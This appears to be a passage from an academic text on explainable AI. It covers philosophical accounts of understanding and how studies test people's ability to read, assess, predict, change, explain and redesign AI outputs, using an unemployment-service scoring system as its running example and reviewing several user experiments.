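Philosophers who accept that understanding involves abilities still disagree about what kind. Many have concluded that understanding is a form of know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and so more than a collection of facts. Sullivan argued in 2018 that this conclusion rests on an ambiguity in the word "ability".

One of her examples is a house that burns down because old 9-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. The owner tells his young daughter that old batteries caught fire. She now knows the cause, but unlike her father, she can't say whether other batteries would have been as dangerous or how to prevent another fire. He seems to have know-how that she lacks.

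Sullivan distinguishes manual skills that take practice, such as a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel, from abilities that take judgement and result in true beliefs, such as a good detective's ability to tell which witnesses are reliable. She argues that all six abilities on Hills's list are like the detective's, or simpler still. Following an explanation only requires comprehending sentences, and drawing a conclusion requires weighing information. Someone who can draw conclusions reliably will also draw the right one in a slightly different case, because that is part of what "reliably" means. Ordinary knowledge depends on the same kinds of ability, so the fact that understanding involves them doesn't show that it goes beyond knowledge.

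This barely changes how understanding is tested, because Sullivan agrees that people who understand can explain things and draw conclusions. Sullivan could say that Jonas, who got Eva's what-if question wrong, never had a reliable ability, while her opponents could say that he had knowledge without understanding. Either way, his correct explanation was not enough to show that he understood.

Sullivan's argument matters more for intervening and designing. She points out that someone can understand why potters centre the clay without being able to centre it. Similarly, April could understand why the system rejected her and still be bad at writing applications, and Sam could understand a system that he could never build. So if participants in a study fail to improve an application, the researcher shouldn't conclude that they don't understand why it was rejected. Speith and colleagues can accept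 this, because they don't expect everyone who understands a system to have every ability.

Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), gives a different reason for thinking that "ability" is too broad a term. Seeing is an ability, but a person with perfect eyesight doesn't understand more than someone with slightly worse eyesight just because she sees more detail. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray understands something, because she had to learn how to do it and can control what she looks for. Stuart calls such learned and controllable capacities skills.

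On Stuart's account, a person has practical understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and deserves credit for acquiring them. She doesn't have to be able to describe her method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists who often developed their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. A careers consultant who knows how to improve a CV but not why the changes work could therefore have practical understanding of the hiring system.

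Stuart's account fits the idea that understanding is something people learn, and it helps explain why recognising seems such a low standard. Reading "10" as tenth place is a bit like understanding a stop sign, a case Stuart discusses as an objection. He replies that when a task takes almost no effort to learn, people may have a kind of understanding, but not one that deserves praise.

The condition about credit is harder to justify for XAI. Suppose one counsellor learns to spot faulty scores in an afternoon because she is good with numbers, and another needs three months of hard practice. Stuart might give the second more credit, but both protect their clients equally well, so an employment agency has no reason to care which of them worked harder.

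Other parts of the account are more useful for measurement. In Stuart's stricter version, people must also correctly recognise that they have the skill, which would restore some of the self-knowledge missing from the six clusters. He also says that a skill is better developed the more it withstands changes in the environment. For example, a counsellor who can spot a faulty score in a quiet training room, but not under time pressure with a client present, has only part of the skill she needs.

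## How is each ability turned into a test?

Researchers had tested most of the six abilities before Speith and colleagues sorted them into clusters. Every such test needs a task, a right answer and a way of scoring. For counsellors at AMS, the tasks might look like this:

| Ability | Task | Item about the AMS score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Read an output or explanation correctly | The screen shows 61% for Eva. What does this number mean? |
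| Assess | Find faulty outputs, or pick the better of several models | Which of these 20 scores would you overrule? |
| Predict | Forward simulation: give the output for a certain input | Which group will the system put this client in? |
| Intervene | Counterfactual simulation: find a change that leads to another output | What would have to be different for Eva to be "high"? |
| Explain | Give reasons, which someone then grades | Why isn't Eva in the "high" group? |
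| Design | Build or rebuild a system to a specification | Write a rule with at most three characteristics that is right about at least 40 of the 48 invented job-seekers, and wrong equally often for men and women |

### Reading an output or an explanation

Most studies don't test recognising. According to Speith and colleagues, researchers usually recruit people who already know the format of the explanation, or teach it to them beforehand. But someone who misreads a chart will probably fail the later tasks, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model was too hard to understand.

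A multiple-choice question can check this quickly if the wrong answers are mistakes people make. For Eva's 61%, the wrong answers could be that she did better than 61% of job-seekers, that she meets 61% of employers' requirements, or that she will be in work 61% of the time. The right answer is that about 61 in 100 people with her record would find at least 90 days of work within seven months.

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, break the reading of an explanation into three stages. Their model is called CUE, for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations, and it pairs each stage with a property of the explanation:

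- **Perception** is seeing the parts of the explanation, which depends on its *legibility*. Red on blue is easy to see, while pale yellow on white is not.
- **Comprehension** is working out what the parts convey, which depends on *readability*. A decision tree with five layers is readable, and one with more than 20 nested branches isn't.
- **Interpretation** is drawing conclusions about the AI model, which depends on *interpretability*. "Loan denied because income is $5,000 too low" supports a conclusion, and "the output reflects patterns in the input" does not.

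How far a person gets also depends on her goals, her experience with such charts and her knowledge of the subject.

To try out the model, Labarta and colleagues showed heatmaps to 455 online workers, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. A heatmap is a saliency map in which stronger colours mark the parts of an image that counted more. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps in three colour schemes, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the AI had classified each image correctly, and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they had worked.

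Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. People with visual impairments were about as accurate as everyone else, but they reported less confidence and more effort, and the gap was wider with Cividis than with one of the ordinary schemes.

Labarta and colleagues conclude that the results support CUE because legibility affected how people experienced the explanations, but this support is weak. They used ratings of effort to measure perception and ratings of confidence to measure comprehension, so only the third stage had a question with a right answer. Nearly everyone was guessing on that question, so it could hardly have revealed a difference between colours. Labarta and colleagues accept that the task may have been at fault. An AI can use the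 right part of an image and still classify it wrongly, so even someone who read heatmaps perfectly would have trouble.

CUE is still a useful guide for writing questions. A tester could first ask which of four marked regions has the strongest colour, then whether that colour counts for or against the classification, and finally whether the AI is likely to be right. A participant who gets only the last question wrong can read heatmaps.

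### Finding faults and choosing a model

To test whether people can assess a system, researchers either hide faulty outputs among good ones or ask people to compare models. Rok Piltaver and colleagues used the first approach in 2014, when they asked participants to check parts of a decision tree. In the 2016 LIME study, which used the second approach, participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies.

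In a recent version, described in *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants see five images that three classifiers have all labelled the same way. Only the explanations differ, and participants have to say which classifier will be most accurate on images they haven't seen. Since the labels are no help, anyone who does reliably better than one in three must be using the explanations.

But participants could have succeeded without understanding the classifiers. The researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifier also gave the more reasonable explanation, so participants only had to pick the explanation that looked more sensible. That strategy would fail in practice whenever a bad model gave a sensible-looking explanation.

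Test designers must also decide how many hidden faults to include. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly outline a study in which doctors correct an AI that classifies tumours. They recommend 20 images with three mistakes, because participants who see many mistakes may quickly stop trusting the system. But if three of 20 AMS scores are faulty, a counsellor who accepts every score will be right 85% of the time without assessing any of them.

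Testers can avoid this by subtracting the share of good scores that a person flags from the share of faulty scores they flag. A counsellor who flags two of the three faulty scores and one of the 17 good ones gets 0.67 − 0.06 = 0.61. Someone who flags every score gets zero, as does someone who flags none. Labarta and colleagues' participants would have scored about 0.03, because they gave one of the two answers in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong. But with only three faulty scores, one lucky guess adds 0.33 to the result, so a trainer grading individual counsellors needs more faulty scores than Stumpf and colleagues recommend.

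### Predicting an output

Forward simulation is probably the most common test of understanding in XAI. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues had people predict how several kinds of model would classify new cases. Piltaver and colleagues had participants work out the output of a decision tree for a given input.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a typical current design. Participants go through 20 training cases and then predict the AI's decision in 20 test cases, where they see the explanation but not the decision. The measure is the share of test predictions that are correct. The researchers chose this measure before collecting data, so they couldn't later pick whichever one gave the best result.

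*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) proposes several variants. Participants can match new outputs to the models that produced them, which also requires knowing how the models differ. Researchers can secretly alter some of a model's outputs and see whether participants notice. They can also let participants study examples for as long as they like before the test and record how long each person takes. This would reveal explanations that help people learn faster without improving their final scores.

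The AMS test would use 20 invented clients and three possible answers, "high", "medium" and "low". AMS itself would have to supply the right answers, since the weights for the long-term score aren't public. Suppose a counsellor gets 14 of the 20 right, or 70%. Someone who picks at random would get a third right on average, so the tester can work out how far the counsellor has come from guessing to a perfect score:

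$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.55$$

Guessing would give a corrected score of 0, and a perfect score is 1. The correction makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of options. For example, 70% on a test with two options becomes 0.40.

The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer are equally likely to pick each option. If 12 of the 20 clients were "medium", a counsellor who always said "medium" would get 60% right and a corrected score of 0.40. The tester should therefore include about the same number of clients from each group, even if real clients aren't spread so evenly.

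### What 14 out of 20 says about one person

The 20 clients are a small sample of all the clients a counsellor might meet, and with another 20 she might have got 12 or 16 right. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a score of 0.70 on 20 questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

Her long-run accuracy probably lies within two standard errors of her score, or between 50% and 90%. We can be confident that she wasn't guessing at random, because a guesser would get 14 or more right only about once in 1,100 attempts. But someone whose real accuracy is 50% would score that well about once in 17 attempts. If her colleague gets 11 right, it would be rash to say that she understands the system better than her colleague does. To halve the standard error, the trainer would need 80 clients instead of 20.

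Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. Suppose 50 counsellors receive an explanation and average 70%, while 50 others receive none and average 50%. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 3 points. The 20-point difference is far too large to be due to chance differences between the groups. So the same 20 questions can show that an explanation helps counsellors on average without showing which counsellors it helped.

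But more participants don't make up for a poor choice of clients. If none of the 20 clients had registered with AMS before, a test with even 5,000 counsellors wouldn't show whether the explanation corrects Karl's mistake about earlier registrations.

### Four choices that change the score

The group without an explanation is the first thing to check in such a result, because without that comparison the researcher would credit the explanation with the other group's whole score. The group without an explanation averaged 50%, or 0.25 after correction, so these counsellors did better than chance although nobody had told them how the system works. They knew, or guessed, that education helps and that long unemployment hurts. The group with the explanation has a corrected score of 0.55, but only 0.30 of this can be due to the explanation.

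Davis and colleagues' "gold standard" is to randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the explanation. They also suggest measuring how well people do without the AI and how well the AI does alone. If the AI alone does best, it may be better to automate the task, however much the explanation helps people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead has the same people make predictions before and after they see the explanations. This needs fewer participants and removes differences between the groups, but people may improve in the second round just from practice.

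The choice of clients should also take into account what people already know. If common sense gives the right answer for most clients, a counsellor can do well without knowing anything about the formula. A better test includes clients for whom common sense and the formula disagree, such as a man with several short spells out of work, or a single father whose care obligations the formula ignores. But it shouldn't consist only of such clients, or people will learn to answer the opposite of what they expect.

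Researchers also have to decide whether participants can look at the explanation during the test. A counsellor who can see the AMS weights mostly has to add and compare numbers, while one who can't also has to remember the weights. Schmude and colleagues took the explanation away in their 2023 study but not in *Better Together?*, so nobody can compare the two sets of results directly. Keeping the explanation visible makes sense for counsellors if it will always be on their screen, but Eva won't have it once she leaves the office.

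A visible explanation can also give the answer away. If it ends with "so the client is 'medium'", the test only measures whether participants can read. This is why *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* hides the AI's decision in the test phase.

Finally, the test can use the cases from the training or new ones. Familiar cases test memory, so researchers who want to measure understanding should mostly use new ones.

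The same choices arise when researchers replace the participants with another AI model, which is faster and cheaper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one AI model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and trains a second one without them. The score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{Sim} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

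The subtraction is essential because an AI model may be able to predict the outputs without using the explanation at all, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns about. Even a fair result would only show that an explanation contains useful information. Finding out whether a counsellor can learn from it would require testing counsellors.

### Changing an output

Researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), it means seeing an input with its output and explanation, then predicting the output for a changed version of the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants must find a change to one characteristic that makes the AI give a different answer. Under Speith and colleagues' definitions, the first task is predicting and the second is intervening. Piltaver and colleagues also tested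 intervening in 2014, when they asked participants which values in a decision tree had to change to alter a classification.

Intervening is easy to grade, because the tester can run the edited record through the system and see whether the output changes. The chance rate is harder to work out, since it depends on the client. Suppose Eva's counsellor can make her a man, put her under 30, move her to a baseline district or remove her care obligations. Only the first change lifts her above 66%, so a random pick has a 25% chance of being right. For a client just below the cutoff, all four might work. The tester therefore has to calculate the rate for every client before correcting for guessing.

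*Rules or Weights?* allows only one change, to keep the task simple. Becoming a man is the only single change on the list that would be enough for Eva, but any two of the others would also be enough, and the one-change limit would leave out this more useful answer. It also matters whether the change is possible in real life. Davis and colleagues suggest asking participants whether the person could reasonably make it, or whether the need for it points to bias. If a counsellor answers that Eva should be a man, the answer is correct, but it is also a reason to object to the formula.

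### Grading explanations

Open questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, but someone has to judge the answers. In 2007, Joe Tullio and colleagues asked people to explain how an intelligent system worked. The LIME study asked participants to find the source of a classifier's failures. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers first agree on the reason for each mistake an AI makes, so that they can compare participants' answers with it.

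A rubric sets out in advance what earns points. For the question of why Eva isn't in the "high" group, it might look like this:

| Points | The answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no cause, or only a false one ("she has been registered before") |
| 1 | Names one characteristic that lowers her score |
| 2 | Names at least two, and says nothing false about the others |
| 3 | Also says that removing any one deduction would not be enough |

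Jonas, who knows the weights but hasn't connected them, would get two points, and Petra would get three. But the rubric has gaps. If Karl correctly names two characteristics and then adds that Eva's earlier registration counts against her, one grader might give him one point for the correct part and another might give him none. Researchers usually find such gaps by having two people grade the same answers separately.

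Suppose two graders, Anna and Ben, sort 40 answers into "pass" (two or three points) and "fail".

| | Ben: pass | Ben: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: pass** | 26 | 4 |
| **Anna: fail** | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 34 of the 40 answers, or 85%. But both pass most of the answers, so they would often agree even if they never read them. Anna passes 75% and Ben passes 70%. By chance alone, both would pass an answer 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time, and both would fail it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, which makes an expected agreement of 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the formula for guessing:

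$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

Kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 are commonly called "substantial" agreement. That is good enough for comparing the averages of two groups, but less reassuring for a counsellor whose certificate depends on the grade, since Anna and Ben disagree about six people in 40. When answers earn points on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between two and three points as less serious than one between zero and three.

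A high kappa only means that the graders apply the rubric the same way. If Anna and Ben both believed that earlier registrations lower the score, they could agree perfectly and mark Karl's mistake as correct every time.

Few researchers have tested the hardest ability, designing an AI system, and Speith and colleagues knew of no study that had. They mention a project in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried to understand part of a neural network precisely enough to rebuild it by setting the connections by hand. Speith and colleagues say a study could, in principle, use this as a task.

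The AMS formula allows an easier version, like the design task in the first table. Jonas's rule, that people with an apprenticeship and an earlier AMS case are "high", is right about 43 of the 48 job-seekers. But it is wrong about 13% of the women and 6% of the men, so it doesn't meet the specification. A rule that also excludes people with care obligations from "high" does meet it, because it is right about 45 of the 48 and wrong about 6% of each gender. To find this rule, someone has to predict the formula's outputs, assess the errors and change a rule to correct them, so a design task can replace several others. However, when someone fails, the tester can't tell from the result what went wrong.

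### Looking at the mental model

A list of right and wrong answers may not reveal the belief behind them. Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who proposed measuring each step from explanation to performance separately, have collected methods for bringing out a person's mental model. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) lists eleven, including these:

| Method | What the participant does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
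| Thinking aloud | Says what she is thinking while she works on a case | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Card sorting | Sorts concepts by how similar they are | Reveals little about events or processes |
| Nearest neighbour | Picks the explanation or diagram closest to her own beliefs | People can overestimate how well they understand |
| Glitch detector | Finds what is wrong with an explanation | Someone has to build in the mistakes |
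| Prediction task | Predicts an output, says how sure she is and gives her reasons | The reasons need analysis, and the choice of cases needs a justification |
| Diagramming | Draws the concepts and the links between them | Takes time |

In another method, ShadowBox Lite, the participant reads a question, such as how a car's cruise control works, and a proposed answer. She lists what is good and bad about the answer, then compares her list with an expert's. She can learn from the comparison, so a trainer at AMS could also use it in a lesson. This learning is a drawback for a researcher if the participant takes another test afterwards.

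Researchers can turn what people say into numbers by dividing an expert's explanation into single statements and counting how many the participant also makes. An expert might explain Eva's score in five statements: her care obligations lower it, her district lowers it, her apprenticeship raises it, her short earlier registration raises it, and no single deduction keeps her out of the "high" group. Karl makes the first three and gets 60%, while Jonas makes the first four and gets 80%.

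The percentage measures how complete a mental model is, but it doesn't account for Karl's false statement that the earlier registration lowers the score. Researchers would have to count such mistakes separately. The percentage also gives every statement the same weight, even though Jonas needs the one he misses to answer Eva's question.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method, because the results may not agree. It cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system didn't predict its behaviour any better, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. To save effort, it suggests interviewing a representative 10 to 12 participants first. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. With so few people, though, only a very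 strong relationship would be clear. Dodge and Burnett (2020) note that many of the listed methods are essentially qualitative, so they are better for finding out what someone believes than for comparing two explanations.

### Do the scores measure understanding?

A test should be reliable, meaning that a person would get a similar score if she took it again or someone else graded it. It should also be valid, meaning that the score measures what the tester says it does. The standard error and kappa both concern reliability. A quiz on the names of the nine characteristics could be perfectly reliable without being a valid test of understanding.

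Teachers have the same problem, because a student's exam answer may not match what the student understands. In *Testing the Test*, Sato and colleagues (2019) gave 22 undergraduates biology questions and asked them to write both an exam-style answer and their thoughts. The researchers graded the exam-style answers for performance and used everything a student had written to judge understanding. The two assessments differed in more than a quarter of the data. The mismatch was about as common on open questions (26%) as on multiple-choice ones (28%), so asking for a written answer didn't solve the problem. Interviews with more than half of the students showed their understanding more completely than their writing did.

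The study covered only 22 students and one subject, so the figure of a quarter may not hold elsewhere. The judgement of understanding could also be wrong, since it too came from a grader who read what students wrote. But the study supports the small precaution of interviewing a few participants after any written test to check whether their scores match what they say.

The circumstances of a test also matter. *How Administration Stakes and Settings Affect Student Behavior and Performance*, a study of 1,578 biology students, was motivated by the concern that a concept test's stakes and setting may change how students behave and therefore what their scores mean. An online worker who is paid the same fee for any answer and a counsellor who needs a certificate could give very different answers even if their understanding is the same.

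In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built a test. They wanted to know whether 35 human-resources employees and 35 job-seekers understood a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups. No validated test existed for this, so they wrote nine questions of three types. Factual questions about terms carried 16% of the points, simulation questions about what the system would do carried 36%, and questions that asked for an explanation carried 48%.

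Six of the nine questions were open-ended, because people can recognise a right answer in a list even when they couldn't have produced it themselves. The multiple-choice questions had at least four options and an "I don't know". The researchers used a pilot to adjust the difficulty so that scores wouldn't bunch at the top or bottom. Two researchers independently graded the same tenth of the open-ended answers, with agreement measured by a weighted kappa of 0.728, and one of them then graded the rest.

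Some scores were still hard to interpret. One participant lost points for writing that they weren't sure how to answer, although their other answers were insightful. Another, asked to explain a choice, wrote "because it is very clear". An interviewer could have asked both to elaborate.

The participants took the same test before and after using the dashboard, and the median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Nobody took it twice without using the dashboard in between, so some of this small gain may come from seeing the questions a second time.

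Verheyden and colleagues also asked participants to choose a characteristic and name the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, but scores on the understanding test didn't predict who would. Verheyden and colleagues think the dashboard made the task too easy, because it shows at a glance which groups come out worst. If so, the task seems to test assessing but measured only whether people could read the display. The content of the understanding test may also help explain the result. Questions on how the dashboard combines its measures into one overall score made up 72% of the points, and people don't need to know that to see which group is worst off.

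Such questions would be easier to settle with a test that other researchers had already validated. The nearest thing is a pair of questionnaires from Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. They developed the questions with experts, focus groups and a pilot, then used data from 1,440 people to check that the answers fit together as intended. But people use the questionnaires to rate how well they think they understand a model's input features, such as "income" or "character". AMS could use them to find out if job-seekers don't know what "type of local labour market" means. The questionnaires don't test whether anyone understands the model, and Rossberg and colleagues don't claim they do.

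No validated test of how well people understand AI systems in general seems to exist, and there may never be one, because the questions have to change with the system. A question about care obligations, for example, is useless for a system that recognises tumours. Researchers could still share a procedure for writing and grading the questions, but Verheyden and colleagues know of no common guidelines even for that. Timo Speith, in a talk included in Stumpf and colleagues' report, counted nearly 250 properties that 160 publications had proposed for evaluating explainable AI.

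Stumpf and colleagues also recommend analysing the answers to individual questions instead of adding them up. Suppose Karl and a colleague both get 14 of the 20 clients right. Karl's six mistakes all concern people with one short earlier registration, while his colleague's are scattered across the test. Karl's trainer can see what to teach him by looking at his individual answers.

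## What do these tests find when people are given explanations?

Most experimenters report only how often a group was right. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, also looked at how people arrived at their answers. They asked 335 online participants to predict which of two labels an AI would choose for a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income, based on five characteristics.

Some participants got no explanation. Others saw an importance chart, whose bars showed how strongly each characteristic supported the AI's decision but not what the decision was. The rest saw an attribution chart, where the colour of each bar also showed which label it favoured. Everyone practised on ten cases with feedback and then took a test, and did all of this twice. People who had practised with a chart saw one in only half of the test cases. Guessing would score 50% on the test.

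| | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart visible | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance chart visible | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Attribution chart hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance chart hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never had an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because a person can get the answer from an attribution chart by checking whether it has more red or more blue. In the forest cases, people did this almost perfectly. Once the chart was gone, they did no better than people who had never seen one.

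Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had practised with either kind of chart significantly outperformed the group without explanations, even when the chart was hidden. Their detailed comparisons support this in only one case out of six, the importance chart for wine. People who had practised with charts also did better on average in most of the other comparisons, but only about one participant in seven got no explanation, or roughly 16 people for each subject. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect, but a claim of lasting learning needs better evidence.

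### How people used the charts

Before the main experiment, 20 students thought aloud while they made the same kind of prediction. The researchers heard four strategies, and then estimated how common each one was in the larger group. These are the estimates for people who could see an importance chart:

| Strategy | What the person does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Works out which label each characteristic favours and adds up the bars | 37–39% |
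| Sensitive-features categorisation | Ignores the chart and relies on a few characteristics that seemed to matter in general | 22–35% |
| Salient-features categorisation | Looks at the longest bars in this case and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the bars and ignores the values | 3–7% |

People who added up the bars in an attribution chart were right most often. Everyone who had the chart did this, except those who seemed to be guessing. When the chart disappeared, between 32% and 65% kept doing it from memory, and the rest switched to the strategy used by people who had never had an explanation.

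Importance categorisation is the mistake of inferring a system's output from how much each feature matters. One student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever its vinegar taint mattered more than its alcohol, whatever the amounts of either. A counsellor would make the same mistake if she noticed that the district often has a large effect on the AMS score and concluded that a large effect means a low score.

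The shares in the table are less certain than they look, because the researchers inferred the 335 participants' strategies from their answers and didn't ask what they were thinking. They wrote a computer model of each strategy and picked the one that best matched each set of 18 answers from a person. Eighteen choices between two labels can't distinguish similar strategies very well, and about 14% of participants matched random guessing best. For attribution charts, an ordinary neural network also matched people's answers better than the strategy models did, on a measure that penalises complexity (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

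Still, the strategies provide information that averages leave out. If a quarter or more of the people who see a chart ignore it, a low average may be weak evidence that the chart is bad.

### Rules, weights and changing the result

In *Rules or Weights?*, the same researchers compared two ways of explaining a whole model. The 340 participants learned about an AI that classified wines or mushrooms from six characteristics. Some saw a decision tree, some saw a list of weights much like the AMS formula, and some saw one or the other at random. Both kinds of explanation matched the AI's answers in 90% of cases. Participants made 40 predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then tried 40 times to reverse a decision by changing one characteristic.

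People who learned from decision trees did much better when they could see the tree. They predicted 79% of the mushroom decisions and 75% of the wine decisions with it, but only 64% of each without it. People who learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. For wine, they predicted 72% of decisions from memory, significantly more than people who had to remember a tree. But for mushrooms, people who could see the weights predicted only 66%, compared with 79% for people who could see a tree.

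The researchers conclude that people absorb weights more easily than rules. This is plausible, since "alcohol counts for a lot" is easier to remember than a series of cutoffs. One student, thinking aloud, followed the right path through the tree in his head but then compared the value with the wrong threshold.

But the participants may have done equally well with and without the weights because they learned little from them. They all saw the AI's answer after each prediction, so they could have learned from those answers alone. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that saw the answers without an explanation.

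Some people who saw weights tried to do the arithmetic, and others judged by eye whether the important values were high or low. In the researchers' computer model of these strategies, the arithmetic did worse than judging by eye for wine (48% against 73%) and better for mushrooms (63% against 53%). The wine data had larger numbers, which are harder to multiply in one's head. Many people who tried the arithmetic might have done better with rounder numbers.

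Reversing a decision was harder than predicting one. For wine, people who had learned from weights succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 27% for people who had learned from trees. For mushrooms, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The researchers don't report how often a random change would have worked, so it is hard to say how good 44% is.

They estimate that people with decision trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of attempts. One student explained that he "did the same change of Sulphates as last time". Repeating a change takes little effort, but a change that worked for one wine may do nothing for another.

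Some of the failures occurred because the tree was an imperfect imitation of the AI, not because participants misunderstood the tree. A person who understood the tree perfectly would move a value just past its cutoff, but the AI's own cutoff was often somewhere else. In the researchers' simulations, people succeeded more often when they moved the value further than the tree required. So this test partly measured how closely the tree matched the AI.

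### Spotting what the AI gets wrong

To test whether people can assess a system, researchers need one that makes mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) made one by training a model on too little data. The model predicted hourly bike rentals, and it learned some absurd patterns, such as demand rising in high winds.

Forty-two people with decision-making jobs saw the model's predictions and graphs of how each feature affected those predictions. Half could ask a chatbot for help with the graphs, and the other half had a page of written questions and answers. In 16 practice cases, everyone made their own prediction and then learned the true number. They took the final test without this help.

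Participants' final predictions were off by 99 bikes on average, compared with 121 for the model, a large difference of about 1.1 standard deviations of the participants' errors. But they did less well on questions about the model, getting 48% right on how it worked (guessing would give 20%) and 33% right on where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%). After correction for guessing, the second score is only about 0.19, where 1 is perfect.

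So people could beat the model without being able to say where it failed, since they already know, for example, that few people cycle in a storm. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have relied on common sense or on rules of thumb from the practice cases, and they plan a larger study that includes a group without help.

The chatbot made no measurable difference:

| | Chatbot | Written page | Guessing |
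|---|---|---|---|
| How the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |
| Average error in bikes | 101 | 98 | – |

With about 21 people in each group, the study by Kruschel and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation in either direction. They don't expect a bigger sample to change the results much, because the differences are so small, but that seems too confident. The participants also made little use of the help they had, so we can't learn much from the study about people who would use it.

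A larger experiment gives more reason to worry about chatbots. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They made a first decision alone, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. They did this ten times, and the AI was wrong three times. One group got the advice without an explanation. The others could explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed questions, or a GPT-4 chatbot that answered anything they typed.

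The explanations made participants worse at rejecting bad advice. When their first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong, participants kept their own answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot, which gave the most fluent explanations.

Explanations did help some people accept good advice. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, people with the basic chatbot switched 60% of the time, compared with 35% of people without explanations. These effects roughly cancelled out. Final accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences, and the AI alone would have scored 70%.

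Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the figures for bad advice come from few decisions, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after the main study. But the gap between 57% and 11% is too big to dismiss. An explanation with this effect would defeat the purpose of letting counsellors overrule AMS scores.

### Knowing which features matter

He and colleagues also tested whether participants knew what the AI relied on. At each stage, participants named the three features that mattered most, out of 11. The researchers compared these with a ranking by Shapley values, the same kind of contribution that Chromik and colleagues showed to their imaginary lenders. The top feature was worth 11 points, the next was worth 10, and so on down to 1. A standard formula for scoring rankings, called nDCG, gives more weight to the feature a person names first and divides the total by the best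 possible one. If the three features are worth $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ points, the score is

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{r_1 + r_2/\log_2 3 + r_3/2}{11 + 10/\log_2 3 + 9/2}$$

Someone who names the features ranked first, second and fifth scores 0.95. Three random picks score 0.59 on average, so a score that seems respectable may reflect little more than chance.

The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations, which didn't differ from one another. The difference is modest, since the type of interface accounts for only about 5% of the variation in scores. It is still surprising, because the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

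He and colleagues predicted that a conversational interface would give people a better understanding than a dashboard, but found no support for this in either people's ratings of their own understanding or the feature test. The chatbots with fixed questions got slightly higher ratings, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The paper's abstract still says that a conversational interface can bring about a better understanding, which these results don't support.

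The feature test is also flawed because participants named the features that had influenced *their own* decision, not the AI's. Someone who knows that the AI gives more weight to credit history might still base their own decision mainly on an applicant's income, and they would get a low score for disagreeing with the AI. People's scores correlated more strongly with how often they agreed with the AI (0.47) than with how often they were right (0.33).

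Even so, the test was more informative than self-ratings. People's ratings of how well they understood the features were almost unrelated to how accurate their decisions were (0.05). People who rated themselves highly were also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

### Does it help to choose the questions?

An earlier experiment, from 2024, gave a more encouraging result. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues taught people about an AI that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the explanations at once in a report. The other group got the same explanations in a chat window by clicking on questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact or what would happen if one of them changed.

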